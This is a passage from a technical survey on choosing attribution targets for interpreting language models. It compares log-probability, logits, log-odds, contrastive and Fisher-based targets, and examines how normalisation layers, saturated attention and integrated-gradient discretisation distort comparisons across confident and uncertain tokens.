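Zhang and Wang compared the error of attribution patching across targets for 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 40.9% for log-probability, 38.9% for the difference between two logits, and 33.3% for the raw logit. After correction, it was 15.4% for log-probability and 9.4% for the raw logit, a gap they attribute to the curvature of the final softmax. That curvature cannot fully explain the uncorrected errors, because most of the error remained for the two targets that bypass the softmax.

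Comparisons with GIM depend on the measure. GIM estimated the effects of the most important heads less accurately than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is unsurprising, since GIM aims to estimate joint effects and the test patched one head at a time. On the sub-network benchmark, GIM scored higher than the five-step correction on five of the six combinations of model and task that both papers report, and tied on the other. A method can therefore be good at finding a working sub-network but poor at measuring a single component, and comparing tokens requires measuring a single component.

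### The final normalisation layer

Gradients also pass through a normalisation layer just before the final matrix. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the residual stream and divides by its standard deviation σ. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The model calculates a separate divisor for each token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2's divisor is consistently larger at the first position and at end-of-text tokens.

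If a head writes the same vector at two tokens and σ is twice as large at the second, the head's direct contribution to every logit is half as large there. Every gradient propagated back from the output is also divided by σ, so the factor 1/σ is common to all components and does not change their ranking. Switching from log-probability to a logit does not remove this factor. Unlike 1−p, it reflects a real change in what the head adds to the logits, although the head's output may be the same.

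A second part of the gradient can reorder components, because changing one component's output also changes σ. For RMSNorm, ignoring bias terms, the gradient-times-activation score for a component's direct route to the log-odds works out as

$$A_c = D_c - \Lambda\, r_c$$

Here $D_c$ is the component's contribution with σ held fixed, and $r_c$ is the component's share of the residual stream's squared length. Λ is the chosen token's lead, which is its logit minus the q-weighted average of its rivals' logits. The lead equals the log-odds plus the entropy of the rival distribution, so it tends to grow with confidence.

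For example, suppose $D_c$ is 1 and $r_c$ is 0.2 at two tokens. The score is 0.6 if the lead is 2, and −1 if the lead is 10. The component seems to change from supporting the chosen token to opposing it, although it writes the same thing at both. The negative score is locally correct, because enlarging the component would increase σ and shrink everything else's contribution, but it is misleading about what the component adds.

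The contributions $D_c$ sum to the lead and the shares $r_c$ sum to one, so these scores always sum to zero. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values normalises them without dividing by zero.

Some neurons act almost entirely through σ. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found these entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models. They write in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. This makes the residual stream longer, so the normalisation shrinks all the logits together and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top choice. For some of these neurons in GPT-2 small, the effect with σ held fixed was only a small fraction of the total effect. Such a neuron has a $D_c$ close to zero, so its score is almost entirely −Λ$r_c$, and it will look more important at a confident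 token even with the same activation and the same share of the residual stream.

Many analysts avoid these complications by treating σ as a constant. The scores then reflect what each component writes, but entropy neurons score close to zero. Baroni and colleagues found that, for the heads of GPT-2 small, this shortcut caused an error in direct logit attribution that averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effects. When they fine-tuned a version of the model with a fixed divisor in place of each normalisation layer, this error fell to zero, but attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. Normalisation therefore seems to explain little of attribution patching's error in GPT-2, and other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax, must explain more.

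Whether to fix σ also depends on the size of the change. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only normalises a vector. Fixing the divisor helped when the original and replacement vectors had the same length or pointed in very different directions, but it usually hurt when they were close together. They expected no benefit for single heads and neurons, which are small relative to the residual stream. Edin and colleagues found a large benefit when they replaced whole words of the prompt, which is a much bigger change.

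### Whether saturated heads and confident tokens coincide

Internal saturation would be a particular problem for comparisons across tokens if it occurred mainly at confident ones, because those tokens would then be affected by both output and internal saturation. Dividing by 1−p would correct for the output saturation, but the components behind queries and keys would still be missing from the profile, which would look very much like a mechanism switch.

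No published study appears to have measured attention saturation and the probability of the chosen token at the same positions, so the link between them is untested. Kramár and colleagues found many signs of saturated attention on their city prompts, which they chose because a smaller Pythia model predicted the answers well. Edin and colleagues used only questions that all their models answered correctly. Neither study included a matching set of uncertain tokens, where saturation might have been just as common.

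Saturated attention plausibly accompanies confident predictions when a model copies. A model that repeats a name or closes a bracket may attend almost entirely to one earlier token, and that token may make the next one nearly certain. But other components can lower the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons make GPT-2 less certain when it continues repeated text, so a sharply focused head does not guarantee a p close to one. A head that always attends to the previous token would also be saturated at every position, whatever the model predicted.

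An analyst can check individual cases without settling the general question. The model run that produced the attribution scores also provides the attention weights. If a head's weights are spread out at one token and nearly one-hot at the next, a drop in the attribution scores of its query and keys is weak evidence that they matter less. Recomputing the softmax with a replacement query or key would show whether they do.

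## Whether logit-space targets avoid the problem

Explaining a logit, or a difference between logits, removes the factor 1−p that shrinks log-probability scores at confident tokens. The target can be the chosen token's raw logit, that logit minus the average logit, its difference from one rival's logit, or the log-odds. These targets compare the chosen token with different rivals, so a component can score highly on one and zero on another. None of them corrects the small gradients caused by a saturated attention softmax.

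### Four targets compared

Let $z_y$ be the chosen token's logit, $z_r$ the logit of a named rival and V the vocabulary size. As before, q is the rival distribution. The third column gives the derivative of each target with respect to the logits.

| Target | Formula | Derivatives | Rivals compared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | $z_y$ | 1 for the chosen token, 0 for the rest | None | Counts changes that raise every logit equally |
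| Mean-subtracted logit | $z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_i z_i$ | 1−1/V for the chosen token, −1/V for each rival | All, equally | Almost ignores the few plausible rivals |
| Difference from one rival | $z_y - z_r$ | 1 for the chosen token, −1 for the named rival | One | Ignores every other rival |
| Log-odds | $z_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}$ | 1 for the chosen token, $-q_j$ for each rival | All, by probability | Changes whenever q changes |

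None of the four derivatives in the table depends on p, so none contains the factor 1−p. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, because the softmax's denominator cancels. But the gradient of a difference between two probabilities still vanishes as p approaches one.

The next table applies the targets to five components whose effects are invented. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and two plausible rival tokens have 90% and 10% of the remaining probability. Every activation equals one.

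| What the component does | Raw logit | Mean-subtracted | Difference from rival 1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the chosen logit by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises every logit by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers rival 1 by 2 | 0 | 0.00004 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Lowers rival 2 by 2 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lowers 25,000 implausible tokens by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are the same at p = 0.6 and p = 0.999. Only the log-odds column is certain to rank components in the same order as log-probability.

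Log-odds give a rise in p from 0.999 to 0.9999 as much weight as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, although the first hardly changes what the model writes. Probability is the better target for measuring how often the output would change, even though it gives small scores at confident tokens. Code that computes log(p/(1−p)) from a rounded p also fails once p rounds to one. Subtracting the log-sum-exp of the other logits from the chosen token's logit avoids this.

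*Layer-wise Target Propagation* explains logits because the final softmax's gradient vanishes at confident predictions. It mentions temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number above one before the softmax, as a possible way to explain probabilities instead. This lowers a confident token's probability, but the size of the drop depends on how the remaining probability is split among its rivals. At a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.999 falls to 0.969 if one rival holds all the rest, and to 0.5 if 1,000 rivals share it equally. Two tokens predicted with equal confidence could therefore still receive scores on different scales.

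### Adding the same amount to every logit

Researchers disagree about whether to use logits or probabilities when explaining image classifiers. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities because training minimises a loss that depends on the logits only through the probabilities. When the model's answer is right, the gradient of that answer's probability is proportional to the gradient of the loss, whereas the gradient of its logit leaves out the other logits' effects. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits.

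They also object that two models can produce identical probabilities and have very different logit gradients. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), they built such a pair from the image classifier VGG19. They added up the activations at the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit:

$$z_i' = z_i + t, \qquad t = 10\sum_k A_{00k}$$

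Here $A_{00k}$ is the corner activation in channel k. Since t is the same for every class, the softmax cancels it and no output probability changes. In the altered model, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for logits changed to highlight the top-left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the heatmaps for probabilities stayed the same.

A short derivation shows which targets this can affect. If the altered network adds t to every logit, the gradient of a target f with respect to an activation h becomes

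$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} + \frac{\partial t}{\partial h}\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}$$

The final sum is 1 for the raw logit, so all of ∂t/∂h enters the score. For the mean-subtracted logit, the derivative is 1−1/V for the target token and −1/V for each of the other V−1 tokens, so the sum is zero. The sum is also zero for the difference between the target logit and one other logit (1 − 1) and for the log-odds (1 minus the sum of q). ∂t/∂h therefore drops out of the score for these three targets, as it does for probability and log-probability.

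So the objection applies only to the raw logit, not to other logit-space targets. The argument from the loss supports log-odds as much as probabilities, because the loss −log p depends only on the log-odds. Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probability as a third option, but its gradient still contains the factor 1−p, which approaches zero as confidence grows. Log-odds address both concerns, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged and their gradient at the output does not vanish with confidence.

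Lerma and Lucas deliberately altered their model and illustrated the effect with a few images, so their demonstration does not show how often ordinary training produces large common shifts. But ordinary training would not remove such shifts. As they point out, the loss does not depend on t, so training sends no correction back through the added connection.

Language models can have large offsets. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports raw target logits of around −100 in GPT-2. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that pass the target's value back through the network so that the scores add up to it. If the target is the raw logit, the scores add up to about −100 and mostly explain an arbitrary offset. The paper instead uses the mean-subtracted logit, or the difference between two logits where the task has a natural alternative to the target. When it tests the scores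 by changing the input, it records the probability, because a raw logit can move in the opposite direction from the probability.

An analyst can also remove the shift permanently by subtracting the average row of the final matrix from every row and, if the layer has biases, the average bias from every bias. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the raw logit equal to the mean-subtracted logit.

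### Averages over the whole vocabulary

Subtracting the mean protects against common shifts but adds little information about rival tokens. In the example above, a component that lowers the strongest rival's logit by 2 scores 0.00004, while one that lowers the logits of 25,000 implausible tokens by the same amount scores 1 without noticeably affecting the prediction. A modified version of Lerma and Lucas's alteration that added t only to the logits of tokens with negligible probability would still change the mean-subtracted scores while barely changing the output.

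Eriksson and colleagues compared logit-space targets on a network that classifies 200 bird species. Heatmaps for the raw logit and for the logit minus the average of the other logits were extremely similar, which they attribute to the tiny weight the average gives each other class. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the weight on each other token would be about 250 times smaller.

They also tested whether the highlighted regions mattered by keeping the regions with positive scores for a class, blurring the rest, and measuring that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. They used only images where a second class also had substantial probability, so the results provide little evidence about predictions at p = 0.999. The weighted contrast in the table, which Wang and Wang proposed, amounts to a log-odds heatmap.

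| Class explained | Share before blurring | After, with raw-logit Grad-CAM | After, with weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The weighted contrast was much better at finding the regions that separate one class from the other. This is good evidence against relying on the raw logit to explain why one answer beat another.

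Cho and colleagues used the mean-subtracted logit for generated text, so components that work by suppressing one plausible competing token get scores near zero. Even if such a component mattered at a particular token, it would probably not have appeared among the top 100 features there.

### Naming a rival

A contrastive explanation is an account of why a model produced one token instead of another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". A plain gradient explanation usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. In the contrastive explanations, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking".

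"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" adapts three attribution methods to explain the difference between a model's outputs for two tokens instead of its output for one. It tests them on pairs of sentences in which one word determines the grammatical choice, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", where "herself" would be wrong. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked the decisive word higher than the original methods did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction.

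The benefit to human readers was small. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient-times-input scores and 65.6% with the contrastive version.

Yin and Neubig also grouped rivals by the context that distinguished them from the chosen word. For "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "European" formed another. The scores for the same chosen token therefore depend on the rival, and an analyst who changes rivals between tokens can make the model seem to switch mechanisms.

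*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with very low probabilities. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The paper's method, ALTI-Logit, divides that difference among the words of the prompt and credits "report", the word that requires a singular verb. The difference would still be about 3.1 if the two probabilities were 95% and 4.3%. The logit difference isolates the grammatical choice, but doesn't explain why the model expected a verb at all.

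The same example shows that a good target does not guarantee a good explanation. Ferrando and colleagues applied two gradient methods and a deletion method to the contrast between "has" and "have". None of the three picked out "report", and they disagreed with one another.

### Rivals for word endings and brackets

A grammatical test supplies an alternative token to compare against, but a forced word ending usually does not. In the platypus line, "ypus" has a probability of 0.999 after "plat". Suppose the next most likely tokens are "form", at 0.0004, and "yp", at 0.0003. Comparing "ypus" with "form" measures what makes the model write about an animal instead of a platform, so a head that attends to the earlier animals could score highly. Comparing "ypus" with "yp" measures what makes the model use one token for the ending instead of spelling the same word in smaller pieces, so the same head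 might score zero.

A rule that always picks the runner-up would choose between these questions based on a probability difference of 0.0001. If the two tokens swapped ranks the next time the word appeared, the scores could change completely while the model's output stayed practically the same. The log-odds would change more smoothly, because they weight each rival by its share of the remaining probability, but they would still mix the two questions.

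Closing brackets cause a different problem, because many vocabularies have tokens that combine a closing bracket with a full stop or comma. Suppose the chosen token is a plain closing bracket, one of these combined tokens holds 90% of the remaining probability, and a comma holds the other 10%. If a head detects the open bracket and raises the logits of both closing tokens by 2, its score against the runner-up is zero, and its log-odds score is only 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Both scores are correct for the chosen token, but they badly understate the head's role in closing the bracket.

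Grouping the tokens fixes this. Let S be the set of tokens that close the bracket. The log-odds of the whole set are

$$\log\frac{P(S)}{1-P(S)} = \log\sum_{i\in S} e^{z_i} - \log\sum_{j\notin S} e^{z_j}$$

The head scores 2 on this target because it raises the logit of every token in S and of none outside it. The derivatives with respect to the logits again add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every logit has no effect. The gradient also does not shrink when the model is confident in the set.

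When one rival token is a useful alternative, comparing the predicted token with it can separate questions that log-odds combine. Comparison with a comma tests whether the list has ended, and comparison with a square bracket tests which kind of bracket is open. The analyst should choose the rival before looking at the scores and report it with them. For an ending such as "ypus", where no particular alternative is of interest, log-odds are the safer default.

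### Log-odds on confident training text

The most direct evidence that log-odds recover information from confident tokens comes from training-data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the documents that taught the model each fact were known. It then scored every token of every document by the token's estimated influence on an answer, using gradients of either the usual loss or the log-odds.

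In one setting, 50 documents supported each fact and an equal number of distractors imitated the wording of the questions. The simplest method, which takes the dot product of two gradients, gave these results:

| Tokens counted in each document | Correct documents recovered with the usual loss | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 35% |
| Ten highest-scoring | 30% | 100% |

For one fact about a rule for sorting objects into queues, switching from the usual loss to log-odds moved the highest scores from the names of irrelevant items to the words that stated the outcome. It also raised the document's rank from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

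The advantage also held on an existing benchmark. The researchers removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's standard scores and by 40% with log-odds scores, which suggests that the model depended on the documents that log-odds ranked highest.

The experiment takes gradients with respect to the model's weights on tokens from training documents, so it does not test whether component scores are accurate in generated text. It does show that the factor 1−p can hide useful evidence at confident tokens. But log-odds restore the influence of every confident token, including uninformative ones, and in the setting in the table's first row, most of the gain appeared only after the researchers discarded all but the top ten. A sum of log-odds over a generated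 passage would likewise give predictable word endings as much weight as difficult choices.

### Jacobian Scopes

Targets can also describe the whole prediction. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score input tokens with three targets that share one formula. Let m be the model's last hidden state after the final normalisation, $x_t$ the embedding of input token t, and v a direction in the space of hidden states. The influence of the input token is

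$$\text{influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert_2$$

This is the largest first-order movement along v that a small change of fixed size in the embedding can cause. It has no sign, so it does not show whether an input token supports or opposes a prediction. One backward pass gives the scores for all input tokens.

Semantic Scope sets v to the target token's row in the final matrix W, which makes the target the raw logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to m most alters the whole distribution, as measured by KL divergence. With π as the vector of all token probabilities, this is the leading eigenvector of

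$$F = W^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}\right)W$$

Temperature Scope uses the direction of m itself. Its target is the length of m, which controls how peaked the distribution is when the direction is fixed.

None of the three has a score that shrinks with 1−p. This is obvious for the raw logit but needs a derivation for Fisher Scope. For any unit direction u, let $a_i$ be the rate at which token i's logit changes along u. Then $u^{\top}Fu$ is the variance of these rates under the model's probabilities, and it splits into

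$$u^{\top}Fu = p(1-p)\left(a_y-\sum_{j\neq y}q_ja_j\right)^2 + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}_q(a)$$

Both terms contain 1−p, so F's eigenvalues shrink as the model becomes confident, but the eigenvector always has length one. Fisher Scope uses only the eigenvector. Liu and colleagues drop the eigenvalue because it is the same for every input token at a given prediction. However, it varies between generated tokens, and including it would bring back output saturation.

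If only two tokens are plausible, the leading eigenvector points along the difference between their rows of W, so Fisher Scope ranks input tokens exactly as the gradient norm of their logit difference would. With more plausible tokens, the eigenvector can reflect differences among the alternatives to the chosen token, so the scores may not explain why the model chose that token.

Temperature Scope avoids output saturation by explaining the length of m rather than the entropy of the distribution. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed direction of m, the gradient of the entropy equals the gradient of the length times a factor that depends on the variance of the logits. By the formula above, that variance shrinks with 1−p, so explaining the entropy would run into saturation.

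### The deletion test for Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion), and Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion). They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, and 1,000 from IWSLT2017, which supplied German text with English translations.

For each passage, they zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens and recorded the change in the correct token's log-probability. They combined the three changes into one number, where a more negative value means the method found more influential tokens. The comparison methods were integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, both with the raw logit as the target, and random deletion.

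The best Scope significantly beat the best other method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On translation, the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won for Gemma-3 4B. Some of the Scopes' wins were small. For Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, Fisher Scope scored −1.32 and gradient-times-input −1.28. When padding tokens replaced the zeros, a Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 combinations.

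Comparing the Scopes with each other is more useful for choosing a target, because only v changes. The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope beat Semantic Scope on average in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.21. The two targets that ignore which token is correct were thus better at finding the input that token depended on. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the words that shift the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on most.

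The test cannot show whether any of these targets prevents a spurious shift at confident tokens, because the results do not separate confident predictions from uncertain ones. The measure also gives confident predictions little weight unless the deletions greatly lower their log-odds. A drop of 2 in log-odds lowers log-probability by 1.27 when p starts at 0.6 but by only 0.006 when it starts at 0.999. An average over passages could therefore mainly reflect the uncertain predictions.

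No method in the test used log-probability or probability as its attribution target. All the gradient methods already avoided the factor 1−p, so the 10 wins do not measure the benefit of removing it. Each passage had only one target token, so comparisons between successive generated tokens remain untested. The scores also covered only input tokens, not internal components.

### Attention gradients under a logit target

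Changing the target affects only the last step of the gradient calculation. For an attention score $a_j$, the input to an attention head's softmax, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a_j}$$

The choice of target determines the first factor in each term. The second factor is how much the attention score affects each logit, and the score affects every logit through the head's softmax. If the head has weights of 0.999 and 0.001 on two positions, the softmax multiplies the gradient of every logit with respect to the score by about 0.001. A target that combines the logits differently still has this factor in its gradient.

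In the earlier example of such a head, switching the target from log-probability to log-odds at p = 0.999 corrects the score for the value at the opening bracket, raising it from 0.002 to 2. The query's score also rises, from 0.000014 to 0.014, but it is still about 70 times too small.

Methods that explain logits therefore often treat attention separately. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which explains the next token's logit. To avoid "overly peaky softmax weights", it replaces the attention weights in its attribution calculation with raw attention scores, rescaled so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. This spreads credit more widely, but the new weights can be far from the ones the model used. For example, with attention scores of 6.9, 3.45 and 0, the middle position has a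 true weight of 0.03 and a rescaled weight of 0.5.

GIM softens the attention weights only in the backward pass. The formula in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows that this leaves the prediction exact but gives the gradient of a slightly different function.

ALTI-Logit avoids the flat gradient by treating the attention weights as fixed and computing how much each position adds to the logits. For the saturated head, this correctly credits the information the head reads from the opening bracket. The method gives no credit to the query and keys that made the head attend there, so an analyst who wants to know whether those changed between two tokens needs another method.

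## Whether integrated gradients avoid the problem

Integrated gradients can give a confident token sizeable scores even when the target is log-probability, because they include gradients from altered inputs for which the model gives that token a lower probability. They can also detect effects that plain gradients miss when an attention softmax is saturated, which changing the target cannot do. Their drawback is that they can rank components differently for log-probability and log-odds even at a single output position, where plain gradients always give the same ranking.

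### Scores that add up to a change in output

The scores $A_i$ of the input features add up to $f(x)-f(\tilde{x})$, the change in the target between the baseline and the real input. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves along the path $\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x})$, and the target changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of $(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point. Integrating this rate gives the total change.

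Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.999 on the real input and 0.05 on the baseline. With log-probability as the target, completeness requires the scores to sum to log(0.999/0.05), or about 3, even though every gradient at the real input contains the factor 0.001. But if the baseline already gives the token a probability of 0.99, the scores sum to only about 0.009. Completeness therefore keeps the total away from zero only when the token's probability differs substantially between the baseline and the real input. It also does not limit the size of individual scores, since 50 and −47 also sum to 3.

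### A sigmoid with few and many steps

Let a single input s be the log-odds, so that p is the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The baseline is s = 0, where p = 0.5, and the real input is s = 6.9, where p = 0.999. With probability as the target, the correct score is 0.499, but gradient-times-input gives 0.007.

Software replaces the integral with a sum. It divides the path into equal steps and takes one gradient per step, and the result depends on where in each step it takes the gradient.

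| Number of steps | Gradient at the end of each step | At the start | In the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.73 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.327 | 0.671 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 0.482 | 0.516 | 0.499 |

Papers use all three conventions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* takes gradients at the end of each step, so it includes the real input but not the baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes them at the start, which includes the baseline instead. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints, whose error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without requiring more gradient evaluations. Midpoints are especially accurate in this example because the sigmoid's slope is hardly changing at either end of the path.

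With few steps, integrated gradients can still give a confident token too low a score. If the real input raised p only to 0.6, five end-of-step gradients would give 0.0996 instead of the correct 0.1. At p = 0.999, the same five steps give only two thirds of the correct score.

Steeper curves need more steps. If s runs from −100 to 100, the probability rises by almost exactly 1, but a five-step estimate of that rise is practically zero with gradients taken at the end of each step and 10 with gradients taken at the midpoints. An analyst can use completeness to check the estimate, comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the target and adding steps until the two agree.

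The same curve describes a saturated attention head. In the earlier bracket example, the head's weight on the opening bracket is a sigmoid of the gap between two attention scores, and the head adds twice that weight to the log-odds. Integrating from a zero query to the real one gives the query a score of 0.998, which equals the effect of removing it, while the plain gradient gave 0.014.

### Unequal weights along the path

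Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be $(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$ times the gradient of the log-odds at one point on the path, and let p(α) be the chosen token's probability there. The identity for a single point then gives

$$A_i^{\log p} = \int_0^1 (1-p(\alpha))\,g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad A_i^{\text{log-odds}} = \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The factor 1−p(α) varies along the path, so it stays inside the integral. It gives nearly full weight to points where the chosen token is unlikely and nearly none to points where it is almost certain. With probability as the target, the weight is p(α)(1−p(α)), which peaks where p = 0.5.

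In an invented example, word A in the prompt raises the log-odds by 2 over the first half of the path, and word B raises them by 4.9 over the second half. These effects are the same for two generated tokens, but the baseline log-odds are 0 for the first and −5 for the second.

| Token | p on the real input | Log-odds scores of A and B | Log-probability scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 2 and 4.9 | 0.57 and 0.13 |
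| Second | 0.87 | 2 and 4.9 | 1.96 and 2.91 |

In log-probability, A has 82% of the total attribution at the first token and 40% at the second. The leading word changes from A to B although neither word's effect on the log-odds has changed. A plain gradient could not have produced this spurious shift, and normalising each token's scores does not remove it. Dividing the averaged result by 1−p does not remove it either, because the gradients were taken at different values of p. The analyst has to divide each gradient by its own 1−p(α) before averaging, or use log-odds from the start.

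Unequal weights of this kind can also account for the disagreement between Nguyen's log-probability and probability rankings for OLMoE.

Because integrated gradients give every point on the path equal weight, long flat stretches can dominate the scores. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on image classifiers with the correct class's logit as the target. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. For the classifier Inception-v3, that point came on average 28% of the way along. The remaining 72% of the path accounted for a tenth of the change in the logit, yet the absolute values of its scores added up to 2.5 times those of the first part. Most of these scores cancelled one another, so completeness still held, and checking it would not have revealed the problem.

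The scores from the flat part were also worse. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring pixels in turn and measured the difference in effect, which should be large if the scores are good. The difference was 0.28 for the steep part of the path, 0.16 for the flat part and 0.25 for the whole path. They point out that explaining the softmax output can shrink gradients in the flat part when the probability there is near one. In the example above, the same shrinking hides B's real contribution.

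They recommend plotting the output along the path and comparing the usual scores with scores from the steep part alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise argues for focusing on the region where the output changes. For comparisons between tokens, that region would have to be defined by changes in log-odds, because using changes in probability would again leave out whatever happens after the model becomes confident.

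### Baselines and inputs unlike real text

Integrated gradients scores each word relative to a baseline input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline on which the output is near zero, and suggests a black image for vision and all-zero embeddings for text. The choice of baseline matters a lot when the ending of a word is forced, as "ypus" is after "plat". If the baseline zeroes the whole context, including "plat", the probability of "ypus" falls from 0.999 to almost nothing, and there is a large change to divide among the words. If the baseline keeps "plat" and alters only the animals named earlier, the probability might fall only to 0.998, so the log-probability scores sum to 0.001.

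Both results are correct. The first explains why the model predicts "ypus" at all, and the second shows how much the earlier animals add once "plat" is in place. But an analyst who changes only the original prompt and leaves the model's own output unchanged will get the second kind of result at every word ending and may get the first kind elsewhere. The total attribution will therefore seem to collapse at word endings, even with exact integration.

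The points between baseline and input are also a concern, because halving the embedding for "otter" gives a vector that corresponds to no token. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that scaled inputs still work because scaling switches on the network's neurons one after another. In 2017 they warned that a rival method, which mixes features of the input and the baseline, might create artefacts because the mixed inputs are very different from the network's training data. The same worry applies to scaled embeddings.

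All-zero baselines may also cause a numerical problem in newer language models, many of which apply RMSNorm before the first attention layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, so if nothing else has been added to the embedding, shrinking it to a hundredth of its length leaves the input to that layer almost unchanged. The first layer's response then changes mainly in a tiny interval near zero, which a sum with 5 or even 50 steps can miss. This is a deduction from the architecture. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the target would show whether the problem matters in a given model.

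Using another prompt as the baseline avoids the artificial endpoint, but the points in between are still artificial blends. It also ties the scores to a particular replacement. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this dependence on a model of vision whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of real neural connections. The study replaced the value of one connection at a time and compared the measured effects with attribution patching scores. Scores that estimated the effect of setting a connection to zero had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the measured effect of doing so. The same scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the effect of replacing the connection's value with an average, and 0.28 with the effect of replacing it with a value from a contrasting input.

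### Early tests on LSTMs

The 2016 study included the first evidence from language. Sundararajan and colleagues took 20 passages, scaled the embeddings of the first ten words from zero to full size, and plotted the probability that an LSTM gave to the next word. In all but one case, the probability started near zero, moved around and then flattened out before the embeddings reached full size. The exception was the symbol for words outside the vocabulary, to which the model already gave a high probability when the embeddings were zero.

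One of their examples is the second appearance of "ual" in a passage about a halt in trading. Plain gradients scored "after" highest, while integrated gradients scored the first "ual" highest, with 0.0042 of a total 0.0063. The integrated gradients result is more plausible, since the earlier "ual" is the best clue to the later one.

The model gave this second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062 and "than", in the earlier example, 0.53, so neither was a confident token. The factor p(1−p) at the real input cannot explain why plain gradients ranked "after" first, because it is the same for every word. The study therefore shows that integrated gradients can help with saturation inside a network, but it did not test them on tokens with p near one.

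*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tests attribution methods on small networks with hand-set weights, so the scores can be checked against a known mechanism. One network detects certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, using counters whose size depends on tanh(u). Raising u pushes tanh into its flat region without changing the network's answers. On the string "accb", gradient-times-input gave zero for every letter once u reached 8, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64.

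However, those scores were not stable. The heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, although the counters differed by less than 0.001 and the networks gave the same answers. An analyst who saw these heatmaps at three successive tokens might well report a mechanism switch. Hao explained logits, so the final softmax did not cause this instability.

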